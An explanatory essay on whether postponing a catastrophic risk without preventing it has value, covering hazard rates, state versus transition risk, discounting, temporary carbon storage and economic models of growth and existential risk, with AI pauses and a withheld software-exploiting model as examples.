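# The value of postponing a catastrophic risk without preventing it

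## Delay, prevention and two kinds of risk

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give access only to selected organisations, most of which maintained important software. By June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many other AI developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

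Many other measures only delay a danger. A government that closes its borders to a new virus usually expects the virus to get in eventually. An export control on advanced chips may slow a rival country without stopping it, and a research moratorium expires. What such a measure achieves depends on what people do with the extra time, and on whether the risk builds up year by year or comes all at once.

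### Delay and prevention

Delay, or postponement, makes a danger arrive later without removing it. A pure delay doesn't change the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, whereas prevention lowers that probability and makes the catastrophe permanently unlikely.

In practice, delay and prevention overlap, because delaying a dangerous capability, virus or technology can prevent the catastrophe it might have caused. Suppose that withholding a model gives software maintainers nine months to repair flaws, and that a hospital runs a program with a flaw that an attacker using such a model would find. If the maintainers repair the flaw and the hospital installs the repair in time, an attacker who gets a similar model in month ten can't exploit it, and that attack never happens. If the hospital hasn't installed the repair, the attack comes in month ten instead of month one. The people who decided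 to withhold the model could not have known whether they were preventing the attack or only delaying it.

Anthropic intended its own decision to be temporary. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would release them generally once it had those safeguards. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has also proposed a temporary delay, but on a much larger scale. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Its researchers do not think that anyone can prevent the technology forever, but they want the world to be ready for it. The delay will have helped to prevent a catastrophe if the world of 2040 can handle superintelligence, but will only have postponed the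 catastrophe if people spend the extra years much as they would have spent them anyway.

A measure intended to prevent a risk can also end up only delaying it. For example, a treaty that permanently bans a weapon but collapses after fifteen years has only delayed the weapon by fifteen years.

### Adding up risk over time

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the cumulative risk is 0.1 after ten years and 1 after a hundred. A cumulative risk of 1 does not make the catastrophe certain, because each year's 1 percent applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe over the whole period is e^(−cumulative risk), where e is about 2.718. This is roughly 90 percent for ten years and 37 percent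 for a hundred.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the formula also works when the hazard rate changes from year to year. The sum of the yearly rates goes in the exponent. Ten years at 1 percent therefore lower the chance of survival as much as one year at 10 percent. A delay improves the chance of surviving to a later date only if it lowers the sum of the rates up to that date.

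Background risk refers to the other dangers and deaths that continue while a catastrophic risk is postponed. Suppose a government delays a dangerous technology for ten years, and all other catastrophes together have a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative background risk is then about 1 percent, which is the chance that another catastrophe happens during the delay. The delay adds to the world's exposure to these other dangers if the technology would have ended them, but not if they would have continued anyway.

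Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived a decent upper limit on the background rate of natural extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. They therefore took 1 in 14,000 as a ceiling and thought the true rate was likely below 1 in 87,000. However, only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record might be luck that every observer shares. To account for this, the researchers modelled several ways in which observers could come to exist. In the simplest model, the correction raised the limits by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if observers need a long and almost fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

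Even at the ceiling, a decade of waiting carries a natural extinction risk of only about 0.07 percent. But the ceiling covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced, not nuclear war, engineered disease or man-made climate change, for which no comparable record exists. These are the background risks that could make a long wait dangerous, and estimates of them are much closer to guesswork.

Background risk also includes ordinary deaths, and how much these matter is partly an ethical question. *Superintelligence 27*, reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, describes a view on which only people already alive count. Developing advanced technology quickly looks attractive on that view, because many of these people will die within the century and the technology might save some of them. But the notes add that once very long lives become a realistic prospect,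 the same people have far more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be less willing to trade safety for speed.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also distinguishes two kinds of risk, and what a delay can do depends most on which kind it postpones. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, and it grows with the time spent there. A transition risk comes from taking a one-time step, such as launching a new technology. Bostrom calls this a "step risk"; "transition risk" is the usual term in discussions of *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

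Nuclear arsenals are a state risk. As long as several countries keep them, there is some chance each year that a crisis or a false alarm will lead to nuclear war, so the total risk is greater over twenty years than over ten. Bostrom compares this to a soldier keeping his head above the parapet. Asteroids are also a state risk, but the risk per year is far lower. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord called nuclear weapons the first risk humanity has imposed on itself that exceeds the natural background level.

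Bostrom compares a transition risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The usual example is the launch of the first superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) describes this launch as a single spike in risk. Soon afterward, either the catastrophe has happened or a system with good aims is helping to remove the remaining dangers. The height of the spike depends on how well people have prepared, so the launch date matters only through its effect on preparation.

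Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, plotted both kinds of risk on one curve, which shows the chance that humanity is still alive at each date. A state risk makes the curve slope downwards for as long as the state lasts, while a transition risk makes it drop suddenly at one date. Suppose a launch carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and other dangers run at 0.1 percent a year before and after it. Starting from 2026, the chance of reaching 2100 is 0.9 × e^(−0.074), or about 84 percent, whether the launch happens in 2030 or 2060. With the later launch, though, people have thirty more years before facing the 10 percent risk.

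Sandberg allows two exceptions, and most of the argument about delaying AI concerns them. First, the launch may change the hazard rate afterwards. If it ended all the other dangers in the example, the chance of reaching 2100 would be nearly 90 percent with a launch in 2030 but only 87 percent with a launch in 2060, so waiting would be worse. Second, the launch itself may be more or less risky at a later date. If thirty years of preparation cut its risk from 10 percent to below about 7, waiting would be the better choice even if the launch ended the other dangers.

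McAleese made the same kind of comparison for a single year. He guessed in 2022 that a year of AI safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. On Ord's estimates, a year of natural dangers adds about 0.0001 points, so the reduction is ten thousand times larger than the natural risk. The gap is much smaller once war and other new technologies are included, and the one-point figure is uncertain because it assumes an initial risk of 50 percent that falls in a straight line for fifty years. His rule, which doesn't depend on these figures, is to wait as long as another year reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in other risks.

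A state risk calls for different reasoning because a delay can move either the beginning or the end of the dangerous period. Had the nuclear powers built their arsenals ten years later, the world would by now have lived through ten fewer years of exposure. If a general slowdown of politics and technology puts off disarmament by ten years, it adds ten years of exposure. Fitch, in a question to Ord, summed up the usual advice as speed for state risks and care for transition risks. Speed is good advice for getting out of a dangerous state, but it would be poor advice for someone deciding whether to enter one. For transition risks, the EA Forum entry finds no general presumption for or against postponement.

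Bostrom considered an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stayed at its 2014 level, so he thought a ten-year pause would carry little risk and might allow a good deal of preparation. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10^22 observable stars and no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a bare star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. Something else, perhaps something that comes before AI, would be destroying civilisations, and waiting would be more dangerous than it looks. Commenters replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread into space, and that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to explain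 the absence of visible civilisations, which makes it more likely that the hard step is behind us. The objection is a reason to be less sure of Bostrom's low estimate of the risk, but it does not supply a better one.

Many real dangers combine state risk and transition risk. The invention of the atomic bomb was a one-time step, but it left a state risk that has lasted eight decades. Sandberg thought that new dangerous technologies would mostly add to state risk in this way, possibly with transition risks on top. Bostrom called even superintelligence a "step risk" on the condition that the jump to it is fast. AI models that find software flaws carry both kinds of risk. The first months after such models spread may be the worst, as in a transition, because so many old flaws are still open. Afterwards, attackers keep the capability and new software brings new flaws, so some hazard remains every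 year. Preparation can shrink the early peak, but a later start alone does not reduce the yearly hazard that follows.

### What people hope for and fear from a delay

People favour postponement for several reasons. It gives people more years of safety before the danger arrives, and a later start may shorten their total exposure. Researchers may learn how serious the danger is before anyone has to make an irreversible choice. Engineers and doctors may get protection into place, such as software repairs or vaccines. Laws and institutions may be adapted to the danger, or a hostile government may give way to one that is easier to deal with. Postponement also raises several fears. A slowdown can prolong a period that was already dangerous. The danger can grow during the delay, for instance if unused computing power builds up during a pause and then allows a sudden jump. A company or country that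 holds back can lose its place to a less careful one. The background risk also continues throughout the delay.

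## What a delay is worth when nothing changes during the wait

In the simplest kind of delay, nobody prepares or learns anything, and the catastrophe does the same damage when it comes. The delay may still be worth something. How much it is worth depends on how people value time and whether the danger would ever have ended by itself.

### Discounting a later loss

Economists compare losses at different dates with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count later gains and losses for less than present ones. Take a loss L due in T years and a discount rate r. The present value of the loss is L·e^(−rT). A delay of D years lowers it to L·e^(−r(T+D)), so the delay gains

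L·e^(−rT) · (1 − e^(−rD)).

The bracketed term is the share of the loss's present value that the delay removes. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a ten-year delay removes 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent, however large the loss is and whenever it was due. At half a percent, it removes about 5 percent.

Much therefore depends on the discount rate, and the usual reasons for discounting fit money better than lives. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts discounting for money because people can invest it and because later, richer people get less from each dollar. Neither reason makes a death in 2060 less bad than a death in 2050. That leaves pure time preference, which is simply wanting good things sooner. Experiments suggest that people hardly have this preference when the benefits go to others, and Ord rejects it, as most moral philosophers do. Many economists hold views close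 to his. In *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, Groom and Venmans (2024) cite a survey that asked prominent economists about very long public projects. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero.

At a discount rate of zero, a loss of a million lives counts the same in 2060 as in 2050, so the delay is worth only the ten more years of ordinary life it gives the victims. The formula gives the same result if L consists of lost years. Suppose a catastrophe ends everything, and each year it takes away was worth v. At the date of the catastrophe, an endless run of such years has a discounted value of v/r. With v/r in place of L, the gain at a rate close to zero is almost exactly v·D, the value of D ordinary years. The loss grows as the rate falls, but the share of it that the delay saves shrinks almost in proportion.

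### Postponing a yearly risk

Most dangers have no date. They have a hazard rate, and a delay postpones the year in which it starts to apply. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe within fifty years is 39 percent. If the danger starts ten years later, only forty dangerous years fit into the period, and the chance falls to 33 percent. The improvement shrinks as the horizon (the last date that counts) moves further away:

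| Horizon | Danger starts now | Danger starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 39% | 33% |
| 100 years | 63% | 59% |
| 200 years | 86% | 85% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With no time horizon, the catastrophe is certain with or without the delay. The delay moves its expected date from year 100 to year 110, which again adds ten years of ordinary life.

It therefore matters a good deal whether anything justifies stopping the count at fifty years. Counting only people now alive gives a horizon of about a century. A better reason to stop is that the danger may end. If a lasting remedy will arrive in year fifty whether or not the danger is delayed, people who get that far are safe, and the delay prevents the catastrophe in about six cases out of a hundred. But if people can find the remedy only by living with the danger for fifty years, delaying the danger delays the remedy equally, and the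 chance of catastrophe stays at 39 percent.

A delay can help in this way even if nobody knows when the danger will end. Suppose instead that each year, including the years of the delay, there is a 2 percent chance that someone ends the danger for good. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a year, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is one in three. A ten-year delay lowers that chance by 18 percent, to 27 percent. The discounting formula gives the same 18 percent reduction, but here the 2 percent is the chance of rescue rather than a discount rate, so even someone who values the future as much as the present should accept the result.

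### If progress brings the end closer

Delaying a danger often delays progress too. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers the opposite case, in which all progress, including science, the economy and morals, moves a year ahead. Because life has generally been getting better, people at most later dates would be better off than without the advance. Economists usually stop there, but humanity will end at some point, and Ord shows that the value of the advance depends on what causes that end.

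Humanity's end may have a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out or an asteroid struck. Advancing progress by a year then replaces one year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which could be far higher. Or progress may itself cause the end, for instance through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. That invention would also come a year sooner, so humanity would live through the same sequence of years with one missing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

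Let v₀ be the value of a year of human life now and v₁ the value of a year at the very end. Moving everything ahead by a short time δ gains about (v₁ − v₀)·δ if the end date is fixed, and loses about v₀·δ if progress determines the end date. Neither expression includes the length of humanity's future.

A short delay of everything has the opposite effect, as Ord points out. If progress brings the end, delaying everything by D years gains v₀·D, where v₀ is the value of a year at today's quality. If the end date is fixed, the delay loses (v₁ − v₀)·D, where v₁ is the value of a year at the quality of the final years, because humanity runs out of time before it reaches the best years. Nobody knows which is true, so the two outcomes have to be weighted by their probabilities. In Ord's example, the final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a general delay would be good on average only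 if the chance that progress brings the end were above 90 percent.

This is weak support for delay, and Ord doesn't offer it as an argument against progress. His calculation shifts the timing of everything at once, whereas a government that withholds one dangerous technology leaves most other progress alone. If quality of life keeps rising in the meantime, people live the extra years at the higher quality reached by then. Ord regards advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a different kind of action, which needs its own defence. The calculation also compares two known histories and leaves out yearly risk. Ord notes that advancing progress could be good even if it brings later dangers closer, provided humanity skips a year of present risk by doing so. A slowdown of all technology would then add a year of that risk. The result also depends on life today being, on balance, worth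 having.

### A temporary cut in risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the risk per period, such as the chance of extinction in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance that extinction ever happens. If the risk is p in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Thorstad criticizes a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, there will be 10^16 future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would seem to save a hundred million of them. But the cut has to apply to the risk over the full billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Several well-known estimates for the present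 century are between 15 and 20 percent. People alive today can perhaps lower the risk in their own century or the next few, but they have much less influence over the ten million centuries after that.

If every century carries the same risk p, then by Thorstad's formulas, lowering the risk by a small amount f in this century alone adds f/p centuries of human life on average. Lowering it by f in every century would add about f/p². The lasting cut is therefore worth five times as much when the risk is 20 percent per century, and a hundred times as much when it is 1 percent.

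Thorstad applied this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme that lowers biological risk by 1 percent. In one version of that estimate, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he included all other extinction risks, at a total of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also limited the programme's effect to this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The 20 percent figure is pessimistic, but even at 1 percent per century, a programme that lowers risk only this century costs $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life saved.

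A delay that removes all the risk for one century is the extreme case of a temporary cut. Here f equals p, so the delay adds exactly one century. Surprisingly, this is true however severe the danger is. Postponing a worse danger removes more risk, but the survivors of the safe century also have a shorter expected future.

The result assumes that the risk never falls. Thorstad mostly sets aside the opposing view, the "Time of Perils" hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. In the fifty-year example above, starting the danger ten years later raised the chance of survival by about 6 percentage points. If a million safe years follow the dangerous fifty, that delay adds roughly 64,000 years on average, compared with ten years if the danger never ends. Almost all of the difference comes from the belief that the danger will end at a time the delay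 doesn't affect, so anyone who claims a very large value for a pure delay has to defend that belief.

### What a tonne of stored carbon is worth

In climate policy, people already buy and sell postponement. A company that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide can pay a landowner to grow trees that take up a tonne. If fire or logging destroys the forest fifty years later, the carbon returns to the air, and the company has in effect only postponed its emission. Most carbon storage is of this temporary kind. According to Danny Cullenward's *The Climate Value of Temporary Carbon Storage* (2023), people remove about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and store nearly all of it in forests, soils and other living systems. Forest owners typically promise to keep the carbon out of the air for up to a century.

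*The social value of offsets* (Groom and Venmans, 2023) calculates the value of storing carbon temporarily in a forest. In climate models, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet slightly within a few years. The cooling stays about constant while the forest holds the carbon and vanishes soon after its release. The storage is therefore worth the climate damage it prevents during that time, discounted to the present. This equals the benefit of removing a tonne forever minus the discounted damage from emitting a tonne when the storage ends.

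Storing a tonne of carbon dioxide for D years is worth a fraction 1 − e^(−(r−x)D) of removing it permanently, where r is the discount rate and x is the rate at which the harm from an extra tonne grows. This is the bracket from the discounting formula, with x subtracted from the discount rate. The harm grows because a later tonne enters a hotter world with a larger economy. In a working paper version, Groom and Venmans (2022) used a discount rate of 3.2 percent. If warming reaches 1.8°C by 2100, 25 years of secure storage are worth 24 percent of permanent removal, 50 years 44 percent, and 100 years 70 percent. Setting r − x to about 1.2 percent gives nearly the same numbers. If warming reaches 3.1°C, the share for 50 years falls to 34 percent.

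Storage can also fail early, or the landowner might have grown the trees anyway. These risks have the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a combined risk of 0.5 percent a year, 50 years of storage are worth 40 percent of permanent removal, so a company would need 2.5 stored tonnes to make up for each tonne it emits. The published article puts the value at one-third to one-half of permanent removal, or two to three stored tonnes per tonne emitted.

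At a discount rate of zero, temporary storage still has value because it avoids real damage, but the damage from a permanent tonne adds up without limit. As Groom and Venmans acknowledge, no number of temporarily stored tonnes then equals one permanent tonne.

The main objection is that equating temporary storage with permanent emission reductions misstates the effect on the climate, even at a positive discount rate. Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, point out that long-run warming depends on total emissions, and removing a tonne and later releasing it leaves that total unchanged. An accountant who discounts the release will therefore record a net removal that never took place. They agree that temporary storage has value and can gain time, but they want companies to report that value separately. Cullenward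 adds that a company that uses temporary storage to justify a permanent emission leaves the world hotter in the end. He objects less to a company that pays for the storage without claiming a right to emit.

Groom and Venmans reply that people who live during the cooler decades avoid real harm, and that an unbroken series of temporary projects cools the planet as much as a permanent one. This is a good argument for paying for storage but a poor one for using it to justify emissions, at least if the goal is to keep warming below a fixed limit. A series can also be interrupted, and *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World*, which describes temporary storage as a possible bridge to durable storage, warns that people may not keep the commitment to switch. Offsetting emissions with temporary storage is easier to defend when the harm they cause is also temporary. In *Temporary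 carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025) matched 30-year storage to methane, which does most of its warming within a few decades. They found that about 87 tonnes of stored carbon dioxide offset one tonne of methane, and that the choice of discount rate hardly mattered.

Temporary storage can also have effects that outlast it. Dickau and Matthews (2026), in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, simulated storage that ended before 2100 under eight emissions scenarios. It lowered peak warming only in the four scenarios where people eventually remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. In those scenarios, the removal brings temperatures down, much like the remedy in year fifty. In the other four, storage only delayed the warming. But because the oceans respond slowly to heat, about half of the largest reduction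 in ocean temperature and in sea-level rise from warmer water remained in 2300, two centuries after the carbon had returned to the air.

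## When slowing down lengthens the dangerous period

A general slowdown of technology can add years in which a catastrophe may happen, rather than just postponing it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who writes about AI, conclude that the rate of technological progress with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. They start from a world that already has dangerous technologies, so standing still is risky too. Earlier economic models mostly assumed that a world whose technology stands still is perfectly safe.

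### Adding up risk by level of technology

In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology, A. They write it δ(A). A covers all technology together, so one level may include both a widespread ability to engineer viruses and the vaccines that protect against them. Technology passes through every level once. If it moves at speed s(A), the world spends 1/s(A) years on each unit of progress, and that unit adds δ(A)/s(A) to the cumulative risk X:

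X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA.

The first integral adds up the hazard year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. As before, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−X). Slowing everything down makes s smaller at each level, so X goes up.

Suppose technology has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts thirty years, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent. At half speed the stage lasts sixty years and the chance is 45 percent. At double speed it is 14 percent.

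If the world enters the stage ten years later, it still spends thirty years there, and the chance of catastrophe during those years is still 26 percent. The ten years of waiting add their own background risk.

Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe over a short horizon. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, but their argument is about whether the catastrophe ever happens.

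Under a permanent halt, the extreme case of slowing down, the catastrophe eventually happens if the hazard rate at the final level is even slightly above zero. Returning to an earlier level is no better. The world of 1924 may have been much safer than today's, but people sent back to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and they might not be as lucky the second time.

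### Protection that advances on its own

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Let the hazard rate be

δ = A·x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here more technology always means more danger, and x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer over time, however fast technology grows. Suppose technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. For k below 1, the cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). If technology stands still (k = 0), the chance of survival is 37 percent. With k at one half, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance falls to 14 percent. With k at three quarters, it is 2 percent. With k at 1 or more, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The starting hazard of 1 per period is unrealistically high, but lowering it wouldn't change the result for k of 1 or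 more, because a fraction of an infinite risk is still infinite.

The thirty-year stage shows the same thing with more ordinary numbers. Suppose that protection, counted from today, halves the hazard every ten years or every five, whether or not the dangerous technology advances, and that the years before the stage are safe. The chances of catastrophe are then:

| Protection | Stage starts now | Starts now, half speed | Starts in ten years |
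|---|---|---|---|
| Does not improve | 26% | 45% | 26% |
| Halves the hazard every ten years | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Halves the hazard every five years | 7% | 7% | 2% |

A later start now helps a great deal. Half speed still doesn't, because it leaves the first thirty years as dangerous as before and adds thirty more. (It would do better if the danger grew steadily within the stage, since protection would be further along by the time the worst levels arrived.)

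Now suppose that protection comes from the dangerous technology itself and improves only as that technology advances. If protection halves the hazard every ten years at normal speed, a ten-year wait leaves the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent, and developing the technology at half speed raises it to 22 percent. A delay therefore lowers the risk when protection keeps improving without advances in the delayed technology. Most disagreements about pausing AI can be restated as disagreements about whether protection would keep improving without advances in AI.

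### Moving a series of risky experiments

Postponing a transition risk changes when the catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is. Suppose the world will run ten experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent, whether they take ten years or twenty. Cancelling the experiments would remove the risk. The economist Chad Jones has built models that work this way, one of which he compares to Russian roulette.

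The pace matters if experiments are more dangerous when many of them happen at once. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress, s, raised to a power ζ. Each unit of progress takes less time at a higher speed, so it adds a risk proportional to s^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk per unit of progress. When ζ is above 1, the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, as it might if the same few inspectors had to check twice as many laboratories, so slowing down reduces the risk per unit of progress. With ζ at 2, running the ten experiments at half the pace cuts the chance of catastrophe from 18 to about 10 percent.

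Most technologies carry both kinds of risk, and slowing down increases one while reducing the other. Suppose the steps through the thirty-year stage add another 0.3 to the cumulative risk at normal speed, with ζ at 2 and no improvement in protection. At s times the normal speed, the total is 0.3/s + 0.3·s. The chance of catastrophe is lowest at normal speed, at 45 percent, and rises to 53 percent at either half or double speed. If the steps were four times as dangerous, half speed would be best. But no speed close to zero can be best, because the first term grows without limit as s approaches zero. *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage from the revised paper that also concludes that the safest rate of growth is above zero while any state risk remains.

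A pause can also change how fast development goes afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company's progress from a system that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and, in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The company's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. If the company pauses for a year at the beginning and learns nothing about safety, it resumes with four times the computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the company spends less time with dangerous models, though it spends longer with a fairly safe one. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance,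 because the company is then waiting with a more dangerous model. These results assume that a faster catch-up doesn't make each step riskier (ζ = 1). If it does, even the early pause could do harm.

### Whether the dangerous period ends

The case against slowing down depends on the assumption that faster progress eventually leads to safety. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a delay can only postpone catastrophe, though perhaps for a long time. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and further progress would permanently raise it to 1 percent. The world's expected survival time would be about a thousand years if progress stopped now, compared with about a hundred if it continued.

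As discussed earlier, a pure delay gets most of its value from the belief that the danger will end, which is known as the "Time of Perils" hypothesis. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations everywhere invent the means to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit them or perish. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that the hypothesis makes reducing risk very valuable only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. He assumes a 20 percent risk of extinction per century during the perils and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 percent per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last ten centuries, it is worth 2.8, and if they last fifty, about a tenth of one century. If the later risk is 1 percent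 per century instead, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries even when the perils last just two.

Pessimists usually believe that risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still, so it is unclear why risk should fall. Sagan hoped that people would become wiser, and Ord has a similar hope, but Thorstad finds it short on detail. He points out, for instance, that several countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's people. A single world government would have at most twenty times as many people to care about as the governments of those countries do, which isn't nearly enough to explain the drop in risk that the hypothesis needs.

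Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. In their model, a society with technology A could consume an amount A. It consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky production. The hazard rate is

δ = c·A^α·x^β,

where c is a constant and β is larger than α. If x stays fixed, new technology makes the world more dangerous. But a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety could bring the hazard down.

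A planner who discounts later years then chooses x to maximize expected wellbeing. While people are poor, extra consumption means a great deal to them, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, another dollar adds less to their lives, and those lives become more valuable to protect. From some date on, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Economists have proposed a similar rise and fall for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar by more than half, which is in line with the usual estimates.

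In the paper's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2050. From today, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and by the same arithmetic a complete ten-year halt would lower it by about as much. Either change is small next to the 35 percent chance that humanity doesn't survive indefinitely. Cutting the hazard rate by just 3 percent at every level of technology would do slightly more good than the ten-year jump.

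The simulation also assumes a planner who will sacrifice a lot for safety. With its numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Meanwhile the share of potential income that people consume shrinks by 1.2 percent a year. Their consumption still grows, at 0.8 percent a year instead of 2, but in the end they give up nearly everything they could have consumed. Governments today are nowhere near willing to do this, and the dangerous period in the simulation is long by Thorstad's standard.

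Thorstad called an early draft of the wealth argument, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he had several doubts. In that draft, consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists fear technologies such as AI and engineered viruses, which become more dangerous as knowledge grows. Spending more on safety may also fail, or create new dangers. For example, anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, which is why Ord considers research into deflection a bad idea. Finally, the argument works only if governments choose well. Every country benefits from safety whoever pays for it, so each would rather let the others pay, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to spend on the distant future.

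Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in a footnote, that their newer model is robust to his criticism. This is fair for the first doubt, since the hazard now rises directly with technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends even the older version, because a design on paper does no damage until someone builds it. That defence works better for nuclear weapons, which need large factories, than for a virus that a small laboratory could make from a published recipe. The reply is weaker on the second doubt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make β larger than α, which assumes that enough money can always buy more safety, and the asteroid example is a reason to question that assumption. On the third doubt, they cite work arguing that present policy is far from optimal, and they concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster progress, but they think the failure would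 have to be both severe and lasting.

Wealth also affects the risk from experiments. Once the planner is paying for safety, faster progress prompts more spending on it. With the simulation's numbers, speeding up would add to the total risk only if the hazard rose with more than the fifth power of the pace. That threshold is so high partly because, in the model, one expense protects against every experiment. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like this, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The authors say this part is not a thorough study of transition risk, and the fifth-power threshold should not reassure anyone much.

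### Delaying the dangerous and hastening the protective

The model's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, so it does not support a case against slowing down AI, at least not directly. Some readers have taken the paper that way. For example, *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slower AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. They expect that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole.

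This policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is called differential technology development. In the table above, the chance of catastrophe was 12 percent when protection halved the hazard every ten years. Delaying the danger by ten years lowered that chance to 6 percent, doubling the speed of protection lowered it to 7 percent, and doing both lowered it to 2 percent.

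The policy makes sense if the order of inventions matters. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes the optimistic assumption that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, so that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. Strict surveillance of laboratories might stop a terrorist with an engineered virus, but so might less drastic remedies, such as cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. The policy also doesn't have to slow science down overall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a programme that would merely direct effort towards goals other than speeding up science, and suggests that a few years of it could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

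But the same research often serves both purposes, as with asteroids. The model that Anthropic withheld in April could find software flaws for people who repair them and for people who exploit them. If AI will speed up medicine and safety research, delaying AI also delays protection, and looks more like the general slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. If most of the protection comes from ordinary engineering and politics, delaying AI looks more like their counterexample.

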